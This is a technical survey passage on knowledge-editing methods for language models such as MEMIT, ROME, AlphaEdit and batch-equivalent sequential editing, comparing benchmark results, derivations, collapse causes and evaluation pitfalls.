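MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch. As a baseline, Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in a row. The zsRE scores use the top-prediction rule, and the CounterFact scores use the comparison rule.

| Method (GPT-J, 10,000 edits) | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalisation | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity |
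|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, repeated | 21.0 | 19.6 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Repeated ROME edits severely damaged the model. It answered 0.9% of the unrelated zsRE questions correctly, down from 27.0%, and its CounterFact scores were at chance level. Fine-tuning scored reasonably well in the table but made the model's text extremely repetitive. MEND left the model almost unchanged on CounterFact, which explains its high specificity.

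ROME differs from MEMIT not only in imposing exact conditions but also in making its edits one after another and in a single layer, so comparing the two doesn't show that the exact conditions caused ROME to degrade with many edits. ROME worked well for up to ten edits and began to degrade at 32. With few edits it generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific, as one would expect from a method that writes each value in full.

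The whole MEMIT run took about 7.4 hours on one graphics card. Finding the 10,000 target states took 6.5 of those hours and could run in parallel. In a more practical trial, the team wrote the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. Liu and colleagues found that batch editing also remained effective at 10,000 edits in a newer model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

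### How much of the change arrives

In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) object that a hidden state contains attention's output as well as the feed-forward output, so MEMIT writes changes into the feed-forward weights that don't belong there. PMET optimises both outputs together at the last edited layer, then writes only the feed-forward part. It also divides the gap to the target by the square root of L − l + 1, so the update at layer 3 of GPT-J is meant to close 41% of the gap instead of 17%.

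On 10,000 CounterFact edits, PMET raised generalisation from MEMIT's 88.6% to 92.8% but lowered specificity from 73.7% to 71.4%. Most of both changes seems to come from the larger shares. With even spreading, PMET's generalisation fell to 78.4%, well below MEMIT's, and its specificity rose to 77.3%. PMET thus has much the same effect as a smaller λ, which also strengthens the edits and preserves less existing knowledge.

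Part of the same team later argued against spreading altogether. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) added each layer's share directly to that layer's output, one layer at a time. The last layer's share raised the probability of the new object by nearly 100 percentage points, but the first layer's share raised it by less than 10. Targets computed separately for each layer worked almost perfectly at every layer. This is a harsh test, because a sixth of a change isn't meant to succeed alone. A better argument is that the spread targets differed more in direction from the separately computed ones at layers further from the last.

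Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and finds a separate target for each. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy in Llama-3-8B was 99.6% with BLUE and 65.7% without it, and its specificity was 83.8% with BLUE and 51.6% without it. In GPT-J, where plain MEMIT already had 98.6% efficacy, BLUE raised efficacy by only about one point but raised specificity from 63.6% to 74.6%. The figures for plain MEMIT come from an earlier paper, not a new run. The batches were applied one after another, so the results also include damage that accumulated across batches and don't isolate the effect of spreading edits across layers within one batch.

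In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall directly in Llama-3-8B. They used AlphaEdit, a null-space method that spreads changes across layers as MEMIT does. After AlphaEdit edited all five layers, about 33% of the gap to the target state remained. Each layer writes only part of its share, as in the worked example, and later layers then weaken and distort what it wrote. Editing more layers reduced the shortfall but never removed it.

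Enlarging the updates raised efficacy and generalisation but lowered specificity. The best overall score came at 0.9 times the normal size, so reaching the target in full is not necessarily desirable. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the target state and use gradient descent to optimise the weight updates of all the layers together, based on the model's final output. In tests where edits arrived over time, this method had the best overall score in five of six combinations of model and test set.

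## Repeated edits and damage to the rest of the model

MEMIT writes thousands of facts in one calculation, but in practice facts go out of date one at a time. Keeping a model current therefore means writing new facts into weights that earlier edits have already changed, which is called sequential editing. This can damage the model in three ways. The model may lose earlier edits, get worse at tasks unrelated to any edit, or collapse, meaning it suddenly stops working altogether. Papers often report these failures as a single problem, but they can occur separately and have partly different causes.

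### Slow decline, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used four random samples from CounterFact and never edited the same subject twice. The newest edit almost always succeeded until a turning point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample. Before that point, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its specificity and scores on four language tasks fell. At the turning point, it lost most of the earlier edits, new edits stopped working, and it failed all four tasks.

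Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time, but it never made the model collapse. When MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the model lost roughly a third as many edits as with ROME and collapsed after about 1,400. GPT-J kept its scores on the language tasks under MEMIT, whereas GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

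Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and question answering. Scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as ROME edits accumulated. Most scores also fell as MEMIT's batch size grew, even when the model received only one batch. A single edit with the knowledge-neuron method brought LLaMA-1 7B's scores close to zero on every task.

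Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive changes to the weights, which they say make the model overfit the edited facts. One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 10% of the entries in W by more than 17.1% of their original value. After 15 edits, 52.2% of the entries had changed by that much. Their method, RECT, keeps the 40% of entries in an update with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. It retained over 94% of efficacy and generalisation and preserved performance on most of the tasks, though not sentiment analysis. These results support a link between the size of the change and the damage. They are weaker evidence of overfitting, because random changes of the same size might also harm the model.

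### Collapse after a single edit

Individual edits caused ROME's sudden collapses. When Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to an unedited model, that model collapsed too. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The facts that triggered MEMIT's collapses did not cause a collapse when edited first, so MEMIT's failure depended on the earlier edits.

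*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the disabling edits to ROME's original code. The ROME formula uses the same key k* throughout, but the code used two versions of it. One was k̄, the average over random openings, and the other was k°, the key from the prompt with nothing in front of it. The code therefore computed

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk°)

If both keys are the same, the denominator is always positive. If they differ, it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, W is the identity, k̄ is (1, 1), C⁻¹k̄ is (0.25, 1) and v* is (1, 3). Suppose that the bare prompt gives k° = (0.2, 0). The denominator is then 0.05 instead of 1.25, and the update is

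[[4, 16], [15, 60]] instead of [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

The new matrix still returns exactly (1, 3) for k°, so an edit can succeed on its own prompt even when it ruins the model.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) explains why the two keys sometimes differ so much. In the edits that caused collapse, the bare key came from the first token of the text, where keys are very different from those at later positions. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 didn't collapse when edited with the same facts, because their software places a special token before every prompt. When the team removed that token, these models collapsed too.

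The fix is to use the averaged key everywhere. With this change, which *Rebuilding ROME* calls r-ROME, the model no longer collapsed during long runs of edits. However, a prompt that opens with the subject still produces the unusual key, so the edit may not take effect. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* therefore also adds a random prefix to such prompts during testing. The faulty code may explain part of ROME's poor result after 10,000 edits in the MEMIT paper.

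### Why an edit disturbs other facts

Correct code prevents the sudden collapses, but editing one fact still gradually harms others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied why, using a small artificial world whose structure they knew completely. It has 2,048 entities, arranged in a ring in three different orders. For each order, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts and found that its hidden states reproduced the rings.

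Nishi and colleagues then changed single facts with ROME. The edits distorted the representations of many other entities, sometimes destroying the ring completely, and the model got worse at recalling facts and at inferring new ones. They call this "representation shattering". The damage increased with the distance between an entity's old and new neighbour on the ring. They report similar distortions in pretrained Llama and Mamba models after edits to facts about the days of the week.

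This suggests that harm spreads because related entities share a geometric arrangement, which an edit to one of them can break. However, rings are an unusually hard case because their facts depend on each other. If B follows A, then A precedes B, and the entity after B is two steps from A. Changing only one of these facts contradicts the others, so even a perfect editor could not keep every other answer both unchanged and consistent with the edit. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris contradicts far fewer other facts.

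### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones, so every edit does some damage to the old facts. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restricts each update to the null space of the old keys, the directions in which a change to W has no effect on them. It finds these directions as follows:

1. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of K₀ and computes C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.
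2. It splits C₀ into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the collected keys use that direction.
3. It discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and places the remaining eigenvectors side by side in a matrix Û.
4. It computes the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except the part that lies in the little-used directions.

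The editor then adds ΔP to W instead of Δ. Since PK₀ is close to zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ is close to WK₀ whatever Δ is. The objective therefore no longer needs MEMIT's term for the old facts:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the update small, and the last one protects the earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, setting the derivative to zero gives

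ΔP(K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I)⁻¹

P does not depend on the facts to be edited, so one calculation serves for all later edits.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the editor protects the common key (1, 0). P then has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, and the new key (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) after projection. Leaving out the term that keeps the update small, the edit is

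ΔP = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

The new key now returns (1, 3), as required. The protected key's output does not change, but the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME. Weighted by how often each key occurs, the squared damage is 4, compared with 3.2 for ROME. Fully protecting one direction does more total damage here because the other direction, though rare, is still used. With the omitted term restored, the edit is half as large and the new key returns (1, 2).

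The projection also limits what the editor can write. If the new key were (1, 0), P would turn it into zero, and no choice of Δ could change its output. A key of (1, 0.1) can be edited in principle, but only its small second entry survives the projection. To return exactly (1, 3) for this key, the edit would have to change the output for (0, 1) by 29. With the term that limits the update's size, the edit would make only about 1% of the requested change. Null-space editing therefore works only for subjects whose keys differ enough from those of ordinary text.

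In a real model, the protection is approximate. Each key in LLaMA3-8B has about 14,000 entries, and with 100,000 collected keys there is generally no direction orthogonal to all of them, so AlphaEdit needs the cutoff of 0.01.

### What AlphaEdit achieves

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in batches of 100. The CounterFact scores below use the comparison rule.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
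|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit does best on all three scores, by a wide margin in LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B also kept its original scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas its scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods.

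Specificity still fell by more than 20 points in LLaMA3-8B, despite a proof that the edits leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample. The key of a neighbouring subject outside the sample may overlap with the edited subject's key in the unprotected directions, in which case the edit also changes the neighbour's output.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the experiment with the original code and obtained nearly the same good scores on the three standard measures (efficacy, generalisation and specificity) at 2,000 edits. Despite these scores, the edited models often generated incoherent text. The text-generation code was partly at fault, but replacing it fixed only the output of the unedited models. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

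Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 50% in all four models, about what choosing at random between the old and new objects would give. At 10,000, it was still 48% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but it had risen to 69% in LLaMA3-8B and 98% in GPT-J. Another 5,000 edits seem unlikely to repair a ruined model, so the rise may come from an error in the evaluation. They leave the question open.

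LLaMA3-8B lost much of its general ability as edits accumulated. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. GPT-J was more robust, though it started from lower scores on several tasks.

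### Three ways to treat past edits

AlphaEdit's main test made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so it changed the weights only 20 times. Liu and colleagues made each edit separately, changing the weights 10,000 times for 10,000 edits. With separate edits, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, although writing 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked. To explain why, Liu and colleagues compared update rules that treat past edits differently.

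Let k_t be the key of edit t and r_t the change that this edit requests. An editor that ignores past edits applies MEMIT's formula afresh each time:

W_t = W_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ(C₀ + k_t k_tᵀ)⁻¹

A history-regularised editor adds the keys of all past edits to the matrix that it inverts, as AlphaEdit does with K_p:

W_t = W_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀA_t⁻¹, where A_t = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_t k_tᵀ

The batch-equivalent editor that Liu and colleagues propose also corrects the requested change for what earlier edits have already done to this key:

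W_t = W_{t−1} + (r_t − (W_{t−1} − W₀)k_t) k_tᵀA_t⁻¹

Here r_t = v_t − W₀k_t uses the original weights W₀, so the expression in brackets equals v_t − W_{t−1}k_t, the error that remains for the new fact. A history-regularised editor would make the same update if it used the same key and target and corrected only this remaining error.

The batch-equivalent rule follows from keeping two running sums. Let B_t = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + r_t k_tᵀ. MEMIT's solution for the first t facts, written as one batch, is W₀ + B_tA_t⁻¹. Write D for the total change B_{t−1}A_{t−1}⁻¹ before the new edit. Adding the edit gives

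B_t = D A_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ = D A_t + (r_t − D k_t)k_tᵀ

Multiplying by A_t⁻¹ on the right gives the new total change, D + (r_t − D k_t)k_tᵀA_t⁻¹. Since D = W_{t−1} − W₀, this is the rule above. After every edit, the weights are exactly those that a single batch of all the facts so far would have produced. The editor doesn't need to store the individual facts, because the two sums keep the same dimensions however many edits are made.

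### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues proved upper bounds on how large the weights can become under each rule. They measure size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

- Ignoring past edits: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + t · r_max / (2√λ_min)
- History-regularised: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + (1 + log t) · r_max k_max / α
- Batch-equivalent: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + r_max k_max / α

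Here r_max is the length of the longest requested change, k_max is the length of the longest key, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C₀. The constant α is a lower bound on how strongly the keys use each direction.

Liu and colleagues use an example with single numbers to show that these growth rates can occur. In it, C₀, every key and every requested change equal 1. An editor that does not account for earlier edits adds 1/2 each time, for a total of 5,000 after 10,000 edits. The history-regularised editor adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, for a total of about 8.8 after the same number of edits. The batch-equivalent total after t edits is t/(t + 1), which never reaches 1.

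The bounds describe the worst case and assume that keys and requested changes stay below fixed lengths, which may fail once a model starts to break down. They also assume that keys use every direction to some extent. AlphaEdit relies on directions that ordinary keys hardly use, so α may be very small in practice and the "constant" bound very large. The order of the three growth rates is more informative than the bounds.

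The order was the same in the experiments, where editors that ignored past edits typically degraded after a few hundred edits and history-regularised ones lasted for thousands. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the edit scores and accuracy on sentiment classification dropped. The history-regularised version lasted longer for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, so much of AlphaEdit's advantage in long runs probably comes from protecting past edits rather than from the projection. The projection also helps, since Fang and colleagues improved MEMIT and two other methods by adding it.

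### Ten thousand single edits

The table shows results for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, with CounterFact facts written one at a time. The edit scores use the top-prediction rule.

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

General ability hardly changed. MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions, so the fall may amount to four questions. The weight norm of the first edited layer still rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, though its growth slowed. On zsRE, efficacy after 10,000 edits was 90.9% and generalisation was 84.5%.

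Liu and colleagues define specificity, which they call "locality", as the share of unrelated prompts for which the original answer is still the top prediction. The "original" answer is evidently the test set's answer, not the model's own earlier one, because editors that leave the weights alone also score low. An unedited model can therefore score well below 100%, so editing did not necessarily cause all the errors behind a specificity of 8.8%. SERAC, one of the editors that leave the weights alone, failed to write any of the facts into LLaMA3 and still had a specificity of only 21.6%, so this is roughly the unedited model's level. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for Qwen3-8B, but the fall from 11.3% to 8.8% means that about a fifth of the correct answers that remained after 1,000 edits were lost.

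Rounding errors also matter over so many steps. The 91.3% accuracy comes from a version that recomputes the weights from W₀ and the two running sums after every edit, and it matches true batch editing to the last reported digit. A faster version, which updates the previous inverse and weights, reached only 81.2%. This less accurate version is the one that finished 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit.

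The equivalence holds for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets, as in these experiments. It doesn't hold for MEMIT's usual procedure, where changing one layer alters the keys of later layers and makes their stored sums outdated. Liu and colleagues tested two workarounds for this case on Qwen3-8B, again with 10,000 edits.

| Method, several dependent layers | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | zsRE efficacy |
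|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 92.1 | 50.1 | 91.3 |
| One at a time, targets from the original model | 89.7 | 48.2 | 88.8 |
| One at a time, targets from the current model | 93.8 | 48.1 | 98.3 |

Neither workaround reproduces the batch solution, but sequential editing with targets taken from the current model had higher efficacy than batch editing on both test sets.

### Other remedies

Several methods trim an update after calculating it. RECT drops entries with a small relative change, PRUNE limits how sensitive the edited matrix is to small disturbances, and AdaEdit discards minor components of the update. SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, keeps updates away from the main directions of the original weights. When Liu and colleagues added each of these to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores past edits, the model lasted only a few hundred edits longer.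 Smaller updates delay the growth of the weights, but the worst-case bound on that growth stays linear as long as the editor ignores earlier edits.

HSE uses past keys when it calculates the target change for a new edit. After 6,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, its efficacy was 64.6%, compared with 96.4% for the batch-equivalent method. On zsRE the two were nearly equal, at 97.8% and 97.7%. SimIE, which adjusts another editing method's updates to protect earlier facts, scored zero on CounterFact and 74.8% on zsRE. Fine-tuning and MEND scored zero after 300 edits, so the test is very hard for methods not designed for long sequences of single edits.

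Editors that leave the original weights unchanged avoid cumulative damage to them, but many have trouble with rephrased prompts. Liu and colleagues compared several of these editors with a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| GRACE (stored replacements for activations) | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
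| WISE (side memory) | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR (sparse added memory) | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

GRACE reproduces every edited answer but generalizes to few paraphrases. Editing the weights generalizes to most of them, with specificity less than a point below GRACE's. Of the other methods, IKE does best on paraphrases, but it depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. In GPT-2 XL, IKE's efficacy was only 61.0%.

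## What an edit changes and what it leaves unchanged

The standard scores test an edit with prompts that closely resemble the one used to make it. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome could also say which country it is now in, name it when asked which tower stands in Rome, give the same answer in conversation as in a quiz, and still remember its height. Researchers have tested edited models on each of these abilities, and the results are mostly much worse than one would expect from the efficacy scores.

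### Asking from the other end

ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the edited layer returns the new value when a prompt contains "Eiffel Tower". The prompt "The most famous sights in Rome are" does not contain that name, so its tokens produce other keys. The update changes the layer's output in proportion to the factor f from the ROME derivation, which is close to zero for keys unlike k*. If f were exactly zero at every token, the edited model would compute the same thing as before, because the edit changes nothing else. The model should therefore still name the Colosseum.

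*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* cites a 2022 analysis by Thibodeau, who found that ROME edits often fail in the reverse direction. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also take their keys from the end of the subject's name, so they should have the same weakness. An editor could add the reverse fact as a second edit, with a key for "Rome", but would have to know in advance that someone will ask the question in reverse.

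A prompt can also refer to the tower without naming it, for example as "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". The edit can then work only if the model has turned the description into something like the key for "Eiffel Tower" by the edited layer. Many questions about the consequences of an edit refer to the subject indirectly in this way.

### Facts that follow from the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences "ripple effects". Their test set, RippleEdits, draws on the Wikidata knowledge base for recent facts, false facts about random subjects, and false facts about popular subjects. They tested an edit only if it had succeeded on its own prompt, and asked only about facts the model knew before the edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four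 of their six tests, with GPT-2 XL's accuracy averaged over the three groups of facts.

| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition, edited fact first | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition, edited fact second | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
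| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The fifth test uses another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", and accuracy on it was at least 86.8% in every setting. This result looks better than the "toothache" failure that Niu and colleagues found, perhaps because many aliases share words with the original name. The sixth test checks whether the model still names Prince's other siblings after the edit.

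Edits to popular subjects did worse on the logical generalisation test, because these subjects have more related facts to update. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, with text like "unknown", and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME in LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

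*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that depend on longer chains of two to four facts, all of which GPT-J can recall separately. For example, if Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" changes too. The benchmark edits up to four of the facts in a chain. It words each question in three ways, and the model has to answer only one of them correctly.

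| GPT-J, false facts | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, with worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning, limited weight changes | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT edits, the model recalled every individual fact in 91.3% of the chains of facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions that combined them. When the edits were real changes from Wikidata between 2021 and 2023, models edited with ROME or MEMIT recalled all the edited facts but answered only 0.3% of the questions that combined facts.

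### Where in the chain the edit sits

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* separates edits to the first step of a question from edits to the second, which these averages combine. For the question "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a first-step edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building. A second-step edit moves the Burj Khalifa, which the question never mentions, to Spain. With ROME at layer 5 of GPT-J, the model correctly answered 28.3% of the questions after first-step edits and 3.9% after second-step edits.

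The explanation is the same as for descriptions, above. The model identifies the tallest building as the Burj Khalifa in an early layer, but after layer 5, so the edited layer never receives the right key. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised accuracy for second-step edits to 10.0% but lowered it to 3.3% for first-step edits, because the model then identifies the building too late to look up its country.

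The paper's remedy is to write the same fact into several layers, so that one copy is likely to be in the right place. With six copies, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from second-step edits, for which accuracy rose to 39.8%, while accuracy for first-step edits fell to 23.3%. But on CounterFact, specificity fell sharply, from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the fluency score fell from 620.9 to 289.8, which means the text was very repetitive.

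Other repairs expand the edit request or leave the weights unchanged. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts it implies. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the success of ripple effects to the similarity between the gradients for the edited fact and the related fact, which might help to predict where such rules are needed. Zhong and colleagues propose MeLLo, which stores the new facts as sentences in an external memory. The model splits a question into steps, answers each one provisionally, and checks the answer against the most relevant stored sentence. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the chained questions about false facts and 85.9% of those about real changes. With edits from 3,000 chains in the memory, its accuracy on false facts fell to 14.2%, still well above MEMIT's 5.4%.

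### Letting the model reason

All of these weight-editing results come from older models, and most of the tests require the model to give the final answer immediately. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* argues that no editor should be expected to pass such a test, because an edit request specifies the model's behaviour on only one prompt. Many sets of weights satisfy the request equally well but give different answers to chained questions, and the request provides no basis for choosing the set that answers them correctly.

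An edit has to change less in a model that reasons in steps. If φ₁ and φ₂ map a subject to its object under the first and second relations, the answer to a two-step question about s is φ₂(φ₁(s)). The edit has to change only φ₁(s), and the model can do the rest with what it has already learned. To test this, the paper asked edited models chained questions as ordinary chat messages, with no special prompt, and had another language model grade how well the replies agreed with the new fact. The table gives the average grades on a scale from 0 to 100.

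| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

These results are far better than the 7.4% that ROME, the same editing method, scored on MQuAKE. For ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies got the top grade and 24.2% got the lowest, so the model usually used the new fact either fully or not at all. Among the correct replies, 81.3% went through the steps in order. Writing out the steps probably also helps mechanically, because once the intermediate subject's name is in the text, later layers and tokens can look it up as they would in a simple question.

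However, the test covers only the easier kind of chain, in which the edited fact comes first and the question names its subject. It doesn't show whether questions like the Burj Khalifa one also improve. In principle they should, if the model writes "Burj Khalifa" before it retrieves the country. Worked examples of reasoning helped much less in GPT-J, where ROME's score rose only from 7.4% to 19.9%, so the gain seems to depend on how well the model reasons.

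### Free generation

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits work for plain questions, which are less demanding than chained ones, under conditions that resemble normal use. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 records from three standard question-answering datasets, and used it to test whether editors could correct a model's wrong answers. In Llama-2-7B-chat, six editors corrected 38.5% of them on average, although papers on editing usually report success rates of about 96%.

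Much of the gap comes from a testing practice called teacher forcing. If the target answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester feeds the model "Wilhelm" and checks whether it predicts "Conrad", then feeds it "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks the next token, regardless of what the model would have written. A wrong prediction therefore can't affect later ones, and the test stops at the end of the target. Yang and colleagues replaced such test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 separate edits to Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the ROME code includes the fix for inconsistent keys.

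| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Add a task instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 |
| Let the model generate its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

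Teacher forcing accounts for 8 to 14 points in the first three columns. Cutting the answer off at the target's length accounts for more, 17 to 23 points, because it hides what the model generates next. When allowed to continue, edited models repeated the answer or added something false to it, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This fits the way ROME finds its value, since the loss rewards the model for producing the object but does not measure what follows. It is debatable whether a repeated name should count as a failed edit, but a user would certainly notice it. GRACE's collapse is more serious because it starts in the second row, where the only change is an instruction before the question. Its perfect efficacy in other tests is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in practice.

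Just over half of the single edits made with ROME, MEMIT and FT-M survived all four changes. Results were far worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Each of three models then answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly when edited with ROME or MEMIT, and between 22.9% and 53.1% when edited with FT-M. The comparison did not include editors that protect past edits, whose edits would probably have lasted longer.

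### What specificity scores miss

A specificity test needs a record of what the model would have answered before the edit, but most tests use the data set's answer instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and its answers agreed with the data set's for only 33% of them. Among those answers, only 0.5% reproduced the exact tokens of the expected answer, since a model may write "MIT" where the data set has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the questions it got wrong, the model still predicted 37.6% of the expected tokens under teacher forcing, because the rest of a name is often predictable from its start.

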